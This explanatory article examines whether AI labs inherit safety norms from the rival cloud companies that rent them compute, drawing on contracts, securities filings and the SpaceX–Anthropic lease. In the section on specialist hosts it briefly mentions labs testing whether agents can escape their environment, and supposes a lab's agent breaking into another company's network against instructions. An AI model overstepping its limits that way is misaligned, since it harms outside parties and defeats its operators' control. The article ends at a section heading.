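# Do safety norms spread through infrastructure dependence between AI labs?

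## Renting computing power from a rival, and how a safety rule could spread

Frontier AI labs develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. Training one of these models and running it for customers takes hundreds of thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. Some labs use a parent company's data centres, as Google DeepMind uses Google's. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such parent, so they rent computing power ("compute"), mainly from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Elon Musk's SpaceX. Most of these suppliers also build AI models that compete with their customers' models.

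A host is a company that rents out compute, and a tenant is a lab that trains or runs models on a host's machines. A safety norm is any rule or settled expectation about safety at an AI company, written or unwritten. Such norms cover, for example, which uses of its products a company forbids in its acceptable-use policy (the part of a contract that lists what customers may not do), whether it pays people to attack a new model and look for harmful behaviour (red-teaming), and whether it reports accidents. The first question is whether a tenant adopts its host's safety norms because it depends on that host, which we call inheritance. The second is whether hosts could bring this about deliberately by attaching a safety condition to the lease, so that tenants who break it lose access to the machines.

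There is no settled answer, partly because most of the contracts are secret.

### Who rents from whom

Cloud partners own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), a running estimate by a research group that tracks AI hardware. The two labs rent largely because they needed compute quickly. OpenAI went from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts two years later, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. A young company cannot find the land, power and money for that much compute so quickly, and established cloud companies had a long head start. Anthropic was also surprised by demand for its products in 2026 and scrambled for capacity, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*.

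Anthropic has since filed to sell shares to the public, which obliges it to tell investors about its largest contracts. Its filings, beginning with the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) in October, are outsiders' best source on these deals. The figures below for Google, Amazon and Microsoft come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), which summarises an amended filing. The SpaceX figure comes from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). OpenAI has made no such filing, so its figures come from hosts' disclosures and company announcements collected in *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (AIStockWire, 2026), and from estimates by the research firm Bernstein reported in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026). Google's deal with SpaceX appears in *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power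 Deal With Google* (Bloomberg Law, 2026).

| Tenant | Host | Size | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Google | at least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | Sean |
| Anthropic | Amazon | at least $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | Sean |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | at least $44.9bn | November 2026 to June 2033 | Sean |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | up to $120.5bn | into 2029 | Zinner |
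| OpenAI | Oracle | about $300bn | typically 5–8 years | AIStockWire, 杨 |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | about $250bn | typically 5–8 years | AIStockWire, 杨 |
| OpenAI | Amazon | about $138bn | typically 5–8 years | 杨 |
| Google | SpaceX | about $30bn | October 2026 to June 2029 | Bloomberg Law |

These figures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft their minimums whether or not it uses the machines, whereas the SpaceX figure is a maximum that Anthropic won't reach if either side leaves early. The Google row also omits a further purchase of Google's own chips for 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic puts at $125 billion to $150 billion. These deals also change quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic's price for SpaceX's machines was $1.25 billion a month; by October the two companies had expanded the deal to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery.

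Specialist hosts with no frontier model of their own also get a share. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI will rent 457 megawatts over six years from one of them, TensorWave. But most of the money in the table goes to companies that compete openly with their customers. SpaceX told its investors, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that it was training its Grok 5 model at the Colossus II data centre while selling capacity there and at the older Colossus site to Anthropic. Google appears in the table twice, because it rents capacity to Anthropic and from SpaceX.

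Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" and could "gain insight" into how Anthropic runs its business. All three own shares in Anthropic and buy its models. Google and Amazon have also promised it further financing. Zinner describes the triggers for that financing as revenue targets, capacity milestones and conditions in other compute contracts, all of which are commercial. Still, a compute supplier that is also a shareholder and a lender has more ways to pressure a lab than cutting off its computing power.

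### What a host can see

How much a host knows about its tenant's conduct depends on what it is selling.

In raw compute rental, the host supplies chips, electricity, cooling and network connections, and the tenant runs its own software on them. The host knows how many machines are busy, how much power they draw and how much data goes in and out. It does not ordinarily know what the tenant is training, what the tenant's red-teamers have found, or what customers ask the model. Commercial tenants want this privacy, particularly when the host is a competitor.

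In a model marketplace, such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Foundry, the host instead sells its own customers access to the tenant lab's model. The host holds the customer accounts, and requests to the model pass through its systems. It can add its own acceptable-use policy to the lab's, suspend a customer, or stop offering the model. Epoch AI notes that the lab may lack operational control over the chips that run its model, so it might not be able to move them to research, for example.

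Marketplaces are the smaller part of the trade. Epoch AI estimates that Claude models sold through hosts' services brought in 20 to 25 percent of Anthropic's revenue from running models in 2025 but used only about a tenth of its compute, because research and training used most of the rest. The compute Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models may equal as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own rented fleet.

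Which norms could spread depends on what the host can see. A rule about who may use a finished model, and for what, could spread through a marketplace, because the host can see whether it is followed there. But a rule about how to test a model before release, or when to stop a training run, covers work done on raw rented machines, where the host can see very little unless the tenant agrees to share information.

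### Why dependence might carry norms, and by what routes

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out this general idea in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), the founding text of resource dependence theory. An organisation needs things it cannot make for itself, so whoever controls those things gains influence over what it does. They argued that this influence is stronger the more the organisation needs the resource, the more discretion the supplier has over who gets it, and the fewer other suppliers there are. They added that the supplier must be able to see whether the organisation has complied, and that the organisation must not control something the supplier needs just as badly.

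A frontier lab needs computing power about as much as any organisation could need a resource, but the other measures of dependence are more mixed. A long contract limits the host's discretion as well as the tenant's. Anthropic has four large hosts and has spent years on software that shifts work between their different chips, partly so that no single host becomes indispensable.

Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell took up the same idea in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), where they asked why organisations in one field become so alike. One of their answers was coercive isomorphism, in which organisations grow similar under formal or informal pressure from others they depend on. They predicted that the more an organisation depends on another, the more it will come to resemble it. They also argued that organisations copy each other when they are unsure what to do, and that professionals with the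 same training carry the same habits from job to job. If a lab resembles the rival it rents computing power from, that is weak evidence that dependence is the cause, because all three processes make organisations alike.

If this kind of pressure does operate between AI companies, it could pass from one to another in at least four practical ways.

The most obvious way for a safety rule to spread is through a contract term. The host can require the tenant to follow its acceptable-use policy, test its models, or report serious incidents within a set number of hours. Such a term leaves a written record, but it can be in force for years without changing anything, either because the tenant already did what it requires or because nobody checks.

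Hosts can also choose which labs they rent to. Anthropic describes the market for compute as "intensely competitive", and when demand exceeds supply, a host can favour the more careful labs. This selection affects which labs have enough chips to matter, but doesn't by itself change how any lab behaves. If a lab improves its practices beforehand in order to be chosen, the process becomes closer to inheritance.

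Safety norms could also spread through shared work. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Amazon's Indiana campus, part of Project Rainier, was running about 700,000 of Amazon's own Trainium2 chips, mainly or only for Anthropic. Getting a frontier model to train well on unfamiliar chips takes long collaboration between both companies' engineers. People who work together for months probably pick up each other's habits about security, what counts as an incident, and whom to call in an emergency. This leaves almost no written record, so a lack of evidence for it would be only weak evidence against it.

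The last is fear of liability. If a host thinks a court or regulator might hold it partly responsible for harm done on its machines, it has a reason to ask for assurances, inspections, or a promise that the tenant will cover its losses, even if it has no views about AI safety. Its requirements will follow its lawyers' reading of the law, which could be stricter or looser than what its engineers would recommend.

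### When a tenant would comply

A simple model helps to show how much force a safety condition could have. Let *c* be the cost to the tenant of complying, *p* the chance that the host cuts it off for refusing, and *L* the loss to the tenant if that happens. A tenant that cares only about money complies if

*c* < *p* × *L*

Anthropic's SpaceX deal shows roughly how much money could be at stake. Sean puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.96 billion and its compute and infrastructure costs at $9.86 billion, or about $1.72 of revenue for each dollar spent. If the machines it rents from SpaceX for $3.1 billion a month earned at that average rate, losing them would reduce revenue by about $5.3 billion a month, a net loss of $2.2 billion after subtracting the saved rent. Over the six months it might take to replace them, the loss would total about $13 billion. If the chance of that loss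 were one in twenty, complying would be worthwhile at a cost of up to about $670 million.

Six months is a reasonable guess. In *Anthropic, Amended*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculate that the two SpaceX agreements could end by early April and late May 2027. They also identify $213.8 billion of Anthropic's other commitments that either carry usable termination rights or depend on someone else's financing, buildings or permits. Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of that money after September 2027. But the revenue figure is probably too high, because a dollar of short-term compute gets Anthropic fewer chips than a dollar spent on its long-term contracts, and because Anthropic could move its most profitable work onto other hosts' machines.

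Even with a generous discount for all that, the sum is far more than a reporting duty or an extra round of red-teaming would likely cost, so a norm of that kind should be easy to impose if the threat of eviction is real. A rule that held back a flagship model for three months would be harder to impose, because it could cost more than eviction.

So the outcome depends almost entirely on *p*, which depends on whether the host notices the breach and then acts on it. A host that rents out raw computing power may well not notice. The tenant has reason to comply only to the extent that refusing adds to the risk it already runs. If it thinks the host may cut it off next spring anyway, to free up chips for the host's own model, complying does very little to protect it. This is a current concern for Anthropic, since Musk has publicly claimed a right to take back SpaceX's computers.

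Would the host act? It gives up the tenant's rent and gets back whatever it can earn by letting the machines to somebody else or using them itself. Enforcement pays only if

gain from enforcing > rent forgone − income from re-letting

The gain might include avoided lawsuits, a better reputation with governments, or the lesson to other tenants. The rent can be enormous. Anthropic accounted for 34.5 percent of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). The whole AI division, which also includes Grok and the Google lease, brought in $7.56 billion of the company's $14.6 billion, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). If SpaceX evicted Anthropic while it was paying the full rate and the machines then stood empty for three months,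 SpaceX would forgo $9.3 billion. If a new tenant moved in the next day at a ten percent discount, SpaceX would forgo $930 million over the same period. The loss would depend largely on how many other labs are waiting for chips.

The power of a safety condition therefore depends on the compute market. Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler, whose estimates 杨 reported, sees little near-term danger for the big cloud companies but expects trouble for specialist hosts once the shortage eases, because they rely on expensive financing and steady demand. A host in that position will not evict a customer over a missing test report. Specialized hardware also weakens the threat of eviction. Anthropic is by far the largest outside customer for Amazon's Trainium chips, so Amazon would struggle to find another tenant to fill the Indiana campus. Oracle may be the extreme case, because all of the $300 billion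 that AIStockWire counts for it comes from OpenAI. In November 2026 Oracle was assuring the public that this contract was fully funded (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*), so it is hard to imagine Oracle threatening to cancel it.

A host with its own frontier model can more credibly threaten to cut off a tenant than a host without one, because it can immediately use the freed machines itself and gains something if a competitor is set back. But this also gives the tenant, and everyone else, good reason to suspect that the host's safety complaints are a pretext.

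### What would count as inheritance

A fair test of whether a norm spread through dependence has three conditions. The tenant must change its practice after it comes to depend on the host. The change must be towards a norm that the host already held or demanded. Comparable labs with other hosts must not make the same change at about the same time.

Each part is hard to apply in practice. A lab may change its conduct to win a lease, so the measurement should start when negotiations begin. The host must also have had a norm to pass on, and a company that only rents out chips may have no position on, for example, how to test a model for help with biological weapons. The comparison is the hardest of the three because the labs share hosts. Microsoft and Amazon each host both OpenAI and Anthropic, so comparing the two labs would show no difference whether both picked up a norm from Microsoft or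 neither did. SpaceX is a cleaner case because its lease to Anthropic has a known starting date and Google became its tenant soon after. If dependence on SpaceX spreads norms, Anthropic and Google should have moved towards SpaceX's practices, and OpenAI should not have.

A change that passes on all three counts could still have another cause, most obviously law. A statute binds every lab it covers, whoever owns the machines, so many labs would change together around the date it takes effect. A law that orders hosts to vet their tenants is harder to classify, because the rule arrives through the host even though the host did not choose it.

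Promises to governments work in a similar way. At Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX), promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks from their models. Companies that rent out computing power and companies that rent it from them signed the same text, so any similarity between their frameworks since then can be explained without the rental agreements.

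Customers may well have more influence over a lab than the companies that rent it computing power. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of its contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Under such a contract, a bank that doesn't get a safeguard it wants can take its business elsewhere the next month, whereas Amazon, with a minimum payment running to 2036, cannot act that quickly.

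Safety norms could also spread when people change jobs. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and researchers have moved among the leading labs ever since, bringing their ideas about how to test a model and when to worry about the results. This is DiMaggio and Powell's professional route. It is hard to distinguish from the effect of host and tenant working together, since engineers learn from each other in both cases. There are too few frontier labs to separate these explanations statistically, so the evidence has to come from dates and documents, such as a clause added between drafts, a tenant's explanation of why it changed a policy, or a host's stated reasons for turning someone away.

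## What AI labs agree to in cloud contracts

If a cloud company passes a safety rule to a customer by contract, the rule should appear in that contract. Most customers accept the standard terms, which are public on the company's website. The largest customers negotiate their own terms, which outsiders learn about mainly when a company has to disclose them to investors.

### The rules for a lab that trains its own model

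Amazon, Google and Microsoft each publish two sets of rules for cloud customers. Their general acceptable-use policies cover everything a customer does on the company's machines, including training a language model. Separate rules cover the AI services these companies sell. These are Amazon's Responsible AI Policy, Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, and Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI services.

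A lab that rents chips to train its own model is not using the cloud company's AI services, so the published terms that apply to it are normally the same general policy that covers an online shop. If the lab later sells the model through Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Foundry, the host's AI rules apply to the customers who use the model there. The lab has its own distribution agreement with the host, which is usually private. Cloud companies' AI rules therefore mostly bind people who use finished models.

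### What two specialist hosts publish

Specialist hosts that mainly rent out chips show how these general rules work in practice. *Acceptable Use* (2025) is the policy of Fluidstack, a host registered in England that advertises itself as a partner of "top AI labs". San Francisco Compute's *Terms of Service* (2025) apply to an online market for GPUs, the chips on which most labs train their models. Customers there buy the use of a number of machines for a stated period at a stated price.

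| | Fluidstack | San Francisco Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Date of version | 23 May 2025 | 18 November 2025 |
| Illegal use | bans any purpose "unlawful under any applicable law" | bans "unlawful, fraudulent, offensive or obscene activity" |
| Harmful use | bans activities "deceptive or harmful to others" | no general ban on harm |
| AI safety | no rule | no rule among the restrictions on use |
| Red-teaming of the customer's model | no duty | no duty among the restrictions on use |
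| Reporting AI incidents | no duty | no specific duty; customers must report unauthorised access to their account |
| Monitoring by the host | not in this policy | may monitor "the use of the Marketplace and Customer Data" |
| Suspension by the host | not in this policy | may "immediately limit, suspend, or terminate access" |

Fluidstack's policy is part of a longer set of terms and conditions, where a host would usually put its powers to monitor and suspend. Two companies are also a small sample, but they are useful because they rent out the kind of raw computing capacity that labs use for training.

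Both companies ban cryptocurrency mining by name, and Fluidstack also bans spam and phishing. Cloud companies have dealt with these abuses for years. Neither company has a comparable rule about developing AI. Fluidstack does forbid customers to use its machines for any purpose where "the failure of the Services" could endanger somebody's life. This rule looks aimed at outages, such as a server failure that takes down a hospital system. It does not seem to cover a model that helps somebody build a weapon while the service is working, although the general ban on harmful use might.

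Read literally, the rules could discourage safety testing. Labs check whether a new model can write working attack code, which means having it write some and storing the results. Fluidstack forbids customers to create or store malicious software, and San Francisco Compute forbids them to store or transmit it. Labs also test whether an AI agent can break out of the closed environment it runs in. Fluidstack bans attempts to get around "any security controls" and any security testing of its infrastructure. A lab large enough to run such tests would presumably ask for an exception, and a host seems very unlikely to enforce these rules against safety testers. But nobody wrote the rules with safety testers in mind, and a small lab with a cautious lawyer might test less because of them.

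The same rules cover some AI accidents without mentioning AI. Fluidstack's customers promise not to use its machines, or permit their use, to gain unauthorised access to anyone's computers. If a lab's agent, running on those machines, broke into another company's network against the lab's instructions, a court would have to decide whether the lab had "permitted" this. If it had, Fluidstack would have a complaint against the lab that didn't depend on any AI-specific clause.

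Cloud contracts can also affect the rules a lab sets for its own customers. A flow-down clause requires a customer to impose the same rule on the people it sells to. Fluidstack's policy has no explicit flow-down clause, but it makes the tenant responsible for data from its end users, and the tenant guarantees that the data and its use will not break the policy. A lab that rents from Fluidstack therefore has good reason to write matching rules for its own users.

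Those users will break them fairly often. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic estimates that customers who violated its usage policy accounted for 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The figure includes all revenue from those customers, most of which may have come from harmless requests, and it concerns Anthropic's policy rather than a host's. Even so, a host that held a lab strictly responsible for its users would usually have a reason to complain.

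### How easily a host could add a safety condition

Under their standard terms, these hosts could easily introduce a safety condition. San Francisco Compute can change its terms at any time by posting a new version, and a customer who keeps using the service accepts the change, though it cannot apply retroactively. Fluidstack requires customers to follow "instructions provided by Fluidstack from time to time". It could try to use this clause to impose a safety condition, but it probably had technical instructions in mind, and a court might not let it stretch the phrase to cover how a customer tests its models.

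San Francisco Compute also reserves the right to monitor customer data to check that customers are complying with its terms or to protect public safety, among other purposes. Its definition of customer data includes the output of training, which would seem to cover the trained model itself. This is much broader access than a provider ordinarily has to a customer's work. However, in the same document, the company tells customers to protect their own data and suggests encryption. The right to inspect a model is of little use if the provider can't read it, and even a readable copy would not show how the lab had tested it.

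If San Francisco Compute reasonably believes that a customer has broken the terms, it can suspend service immediately. The customer still owes all its fees, and the company accepts no liability for the interruption. The company can also end the relationship on ten days' notice without giving a reason. In the earlier model, this means the host can make *p*, the chance of losing access, as high as it wants. But the customer can also leave on ten days' notice, and a customer who has rented a few machines for a short period can probably find others, so the threat of losing access is often weak.

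San Francisco Compute can suspend a customer if it reasonably believes it must do so to avoid breaching or losing a contract with one of its own suppliers. If one of those suppliers, such as a data centre owner, adopted a safety condition, San Francisco Compute might therefore have to enforce that condition against customers who had never dealt with the supplier, even if the company had no view on AI safety itself.

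American export controls already reach customers through these contracts. San Francisco Compute's customers must confirm that they are not based in embargoed countries or on various US government lists of restricted parties, and that they will not use the service to deal with anyone who is. These terms are far more detailed than the company's single sentence on acceptable use. That makes sense, because the government can punish the company for breaking trade law, while nobody seems likely to punish it if a customer skips red-teaming. This is good evidence that a hosting contract can impose detailed rules on customers, although these rules come from the government rather than the host.

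For other kinds of legal trouble, the company requires customers to cover its losses if a third party sues over their breach of the terms, and it disclaims responsibility for what they do. At least in this contract, fear of liability has led the company to protect its own finances without asking how customers manage risk. The promise to cover losses still gives customers a reason to be careful, provided they have enough money to honour it.

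### Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft

A lab spending tens of billions of dollars wants more security than ten days' notice provides. Zinner reports from the October filing that Anthropic can end its Google, Amazon and Microsoft agreements only if the supplier commits an "uncured material breach", meaning a serious breach of the contract that it fails to put right. Failing to supply the machines would be an example. Under the Microsoft agreement, Anthropic can also cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

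AIStockWire attributes the same exit terms to Anthropic's *S-1/A-2*, the amendment of 10 November. Sean, working from an amendment filed eight days earlier, lists the exit for breach for Amazon and Microsoft, but for Google mentions only the duty to make up any shortfall in spending. The exit terms therefore appear to have stayed the same while the amounts changed. The Google contract's minimum rose from about $114.5 billion in the October filing to $121.3 billion a week later.

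These contracts are unusually hard to cancel. AIStockWire lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts, including these three, as non-cancelable, and no other buyer in its tracker has a contract with that label. Another $218 billion of Anthropic's contracts can be partly canceled. SpaceX's agreements are easier to end, since either company can do so on 90 days' notice after an initial period.

A contract that is hard to leave can help or hinder a host that wants to add a safety condition. If one of the three hosts has the right to change its acceptable-use policy during the contract, and Anthropic has agreed to follow the current version, then Anthropic could not leave over a new rule it disliked. It would be more firmly bound than any customer of San Francisco Compute. But a tenant with this much at stake would normally push for a fixed set of rules, and the host would then have to wait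 until the contract was renegotiated. Amazon's minimum runs until 2036. Nobody outside the companies knows which arrangement they chose.

All of these exit rights belong to Anthropic. Zinner, Sean and AIStockWire do not describe when Google, Amazon or Microsoft may suspend the service or end the contract. Zinner reports that SpaceX can leave without giving a reason. If Google had a similar right, Anthropic would probably have told investors, because it would make the supply much less secure. But cloud companies commonly have a right to suspend customers that break the rules, so Anthropic's lawyers might have seen no need to mention one.

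In a passage quoted by Forlini, Anthropic also worries that what these competitors learn about its operations "could inform their competitive strategies". A safety condition could make this worse, because a host would want to see Anthropic's test results to check that it had tested a model properly. Those results might show a rival what the model can do months before release, so Anthropic would have a good commercial reason to refuse the condition even if it agreed with the safety rule. An independent inspector who told the host only whether Anthropic had passed would remove much of the problem.

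Anthropic is also trying to depend less on these hosts. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips in dedicated data centres, while outside partners secure the buildings and power and manage the sites. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five-year leases, excluding interest, and Anthropic expects the programme to make up a growing share of its compute. The partners can still fail to deliver or fall out with Anthropic. But a partner without its own frontier model is less likely to have rules about testing one, so Anthropic may inherit fewer such rules.

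### What it would cost a host to suspend a large tenant

If Amazon switched off some of the machines Anthropic uses because Anthropic had skipped a safety test, the cost to Amazon would depend on details that neither company has made public.

If the contract lets Amazon suspend Anthropic's service while Anthropic still owes the minimum payment, enforcement costs Amazon very little. Amazon keeps the rent and may also get to use the machines. San Francisco Compute's published terms work in roughly this way, since a suspended customer keeps paying. Under such terms, even a host that couldn't rent its chips to anyone else could afford to be strict.

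The contract might instead reduce the minimum for any period when Amazon withholds service. Sean calculates that Amazon's minimum averages about $11.0 billion a year, so suspending all service for three months would then cost Amazon up to about $2.75 billion, depending on whether it found another use for the machines. Zinner notes that Anthropic's duty to make up a shortfall at Google and Amazon has certain adjustments and exceptions. These could include such a reduction.

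Amazon might also have no right to suspend service over a safety test. The suspension would then be a breach, quite possibly a material one. Unless Amazon restored the service, Anthropic could end the contract and stop paying, and Amazon would stand to lose whatever remained of the $110 billion. That is too large a risk to take over a missing report, so hosts have a reason to write detailed safety conditions into their contracts. An informal understanding may work while both companies are on good terms, but it is a poor basis for cutting off a customer of this size.

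A contract can also make a breach expensive without cutting off service. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement with the chip company Broadcom, which leases equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary. Anthropic can cover the rent by issuing up to $42 billion in notes, which are promises to pay later. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest, but the rate is 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period".

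There is no sign that a Breach Period has anything to do with AI safety, but a safety condition could use the same design. On $10 billion of notes, the extra four percentage points of interest come to $400 million a year. That pressure is similar in scale to the one-in-twenty chance of eviction in the earlier SpaceX example, and a supplier is much more likely to charge a higher rate than to evict a customer that brings in billions. The machines also keep running, so the breach doesn't disrupt service for the lab's own customers.

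### What the public documents leave out

Rijo went through the 33 exhibits that Anthropic attached to its October filing. They include the company's charter documents, a credit agreement, a chip lease, two office leases, and five financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google. Rijo's list contains no cloud-hosting contract with Google, Amazon, Microsoft or SpaceX, so investors have only Anthropic's summary of the terms on which it rents most of its computing power.

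US securities rules generally let a company leave out contracts made in the ordinary course of business, unless its business depends substantially on one of them. Anthropic may judge that, because it uses several hosts, it does not depend substantially on any one of them. It could also add contracts in a later amendment.

Anthropic has blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements that it did attach. The missing details include prices for blocks of chips, the revenue targets tied to Google's financing, and the amounts of capacity tied to Amazon's. Anthropic cites a rule that lets a company remove information that it treats as private or confidential and that is not material, meaning roughly that a reasonable investor would not consider it important.

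Public filings can also omit whole relationships. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's November prospectus with its partners' filings from the same year and counted eighteen ties, such as supply contracts and shareholdings. Both sides named four of them, only Anthropic named eight, only the partner named four, and neither named the other two. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai, but its prospectus does not name Akamai. Since the prospectus can omit the name of such a large supplier, it could also omit a paragraph about incident reports.

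The conditions that Anthropic has disclosed are commercial. According to Cape Fear Advisors, its deal with the chip company AMD has conditions on pricing, financing and capacity. Anthropic's commitment to the cloud company Lambda shrinks by $34.9 billion if Lambda does not secure the lease on its building. These companies are evidently willing to make very large contracts conditional, yet no disclosed condition concerns the safety of a model. But Anthropic would be most likely to disclose commercial conditions anyway, because investors mostly want to know whether the machines will arrive and who has to pay for them.

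How much the silence tells us depends on what kind of clause we are looking for. Let *q* be the chance, before anyone looks at the documents, that a contract contains a certain safety clause. Let *d* be the chance that the public documents would mention the clause if it existed. If they do not mention it, the chance that it exists becomes

*q*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *qd*)

We can assume a 30 percent chance that Amazon's contract contains a mild clause, such as a duty to report serious incidents. A lawyer preparing a prospectus would probably leave it out, so we can set *d*, the chance that the prospectus would mention the clause if it existed, at 10 percent. Finding no mention of it then lowers the chance that the clause exists only from 30 to about 28 percent.

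A clause that lets Amazon turn off the machines if a model fails a safety test could wipe out a large part of Anthropic's revenue, so Anthropic would almost certainly have to warn investors about it. With *d* at 80 percent and the same starting point, finding no warning lowers the chance that the clause exists to about 8 percent. These inputs are guesses, and a warning might be too vague for a reader to recognise, but the difference is large enough to matter. Anthropic's filings give us some reason to doubt that its big hosts can shut it down over a failed safety test, and almost no information about whether it has agreed to report incidents or follow a host's acceptable-use policy.

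Outsiders know even less about the contracts of OpenAI, which has filed no prospectus. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion in contracts and could not find out whether OpenAI can cancel $688 billion of that. The rest, with the specialist host CoreWeave and the chip company Cerebras, can be partly cancelled. Where even basic exit terms are not public, a safety clause probably would not be either, so *d* is close to zero and failing to find one is hardly evidence that none exists.

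## SpaceX and Anthropic: a claimed right to take back the computers

In May 2026, Elon Musk said that SpaceX had kept the right to take back the computers it was leasing to Anthropic if Anthropic acted unsafely. Anthropic has not disclosed any such right in its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

Musk was an unlikely person to rent computers to Anthropic. In February he had called the company "evil" and "misanthropic" on X, his social network, and accused it of hating Western civilisation (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago*). But Anthropic was severely short of computers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told developers that revenue and usage had grown in the first quarter at an annualised rate of 80 times, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). SpaceX had computers to spare. Early in the year it had bought Musk's AI company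 xAI, and with it Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that xAI built to train its Grok models. Grok's training had since moved to the larger Colossus 2.

On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and over 300 megawatts of power. Anthropic and SpaceX would also look into building data centres in space, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026).

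By the next day Musk had given his own account on X, which *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) reproduces. He said he had spent much of the previous week with senior Anthropic staff to understand how they ensure that Claude is "good for humanity", and "was impressed". He said SpaceX would rent compute to AI companies that were "taking the right steps" to that end, and would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if a customer's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity".

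### What the posts, the announcement and the filings contain

Musk's posts, the companies' announcements and their securities filings give different accounts of the deal. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares most of these accounts.

| Date in 2026 | Record | Length and exit | Taking the machines back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Anthropic's announcement | not given | no mention |
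| by 7 May | Musk's posts | not given | if the AI harms humanity |
| 20 May | SpaceX's first public filing | to May 2029; either side can leave on 90 days' notice | no reason needed |
| 28 May | Musk's posts | 180 days, then 90 days' notice | if compute gets "super tight" |
| 12 June | SpaceX's final prospectus | three months, then 90 days' notice | no reason needed |
| 26 October | Anthropic's filing | into 2029; fixed until January and March 2027, then 90 days' notice | no reason needed |

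The length of the lease also caused confusion. The headline figure in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) is the monthly price multiplied over three years. A week later, Musk wrote that SpaceX had committed to only 180 days. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* valued a lease of that length at no more than $7.5 billion.

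Roytburg looked for the harm condition in the press release and did not find it. She could not establish whether the contract contained it. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, dates the original agreement to 3 May, a few days before Musk's post, and a company cannot normally add a term to a signed contract by posting about it. If the contract did not already contain the right, Musk was describing something he wanted, or perhaps loosely describing the ordinary right to leave on 90 days' notice. The companies have since amended the agreements, so they could have added the condition later.

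SpaceX had a good opportunity to mention the claimed right when the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked on 29 May whether it had considered filing the Anthropic agreement. SpaceX's lawyers replied on 1 June that it did not need to, because the business did not depend on that contract. Either side could leave on 90 days' notice "without adverse contractual consequences", and SpaceX had negotiated for that exit partly for flexibility. The passages from the reply that Cape Fear Advisors quote are all about commercial flexibility. But a safety clause would not have helped the lawyers' argument much, so they had little reason to mention one.

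Anthropic had more reason to disclose the condition, because it would threaten Anthropic's own supply. The passage on SpaceX in Anthropic's October filing describes two fixed periods, after which either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. TMTPost's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026) reported the same exit terms from a November filing. Neither account mentions a separate right to take back the computers because of harm.

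The previous section's formula for silent documents gives a rough estimate of how much Anthropic's silence lowers the chance that the contract contained the right. Suppose that chance was 50 percent after Musk's post, and that Anthropic would have disclosed such a right with 80 percent probability. Its silence would then lower the chance to about 17 percent. That may be too low, since the filing's risk factors could include a vaguer warning. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) describes the $120.5 billion total as a ceiling that the parties can reduce or cancel "under certain conditions", so the contract may contain terms that outsiders have not seen.

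The October terms also made it harder for SpaceX to take the machines back. Under the June prospectus, either side could give notice from about August. By October the deal had grown, and neither side could leave until the following year. Cape Fear Advisors read this as barring any notice before January. It could also mean that SpaceX could give notice earlier, to take effect when the fixed period ends. Either way, unless the contract has a separate clause about harm, SpaceX gave up its power to remove Anthropic for months in return for a much bigger contract. If SpaceX had seriously expected to need that power for safety reasons, it probably would have kept it.

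From early 2027, the harm condition will hardly matter legally, because SpaceX will be able to end each agreement for any reason. A safety clause would then add only the ability to act sooner than the 90 days an ordinary exit takes.

### How the condition would work as a rule

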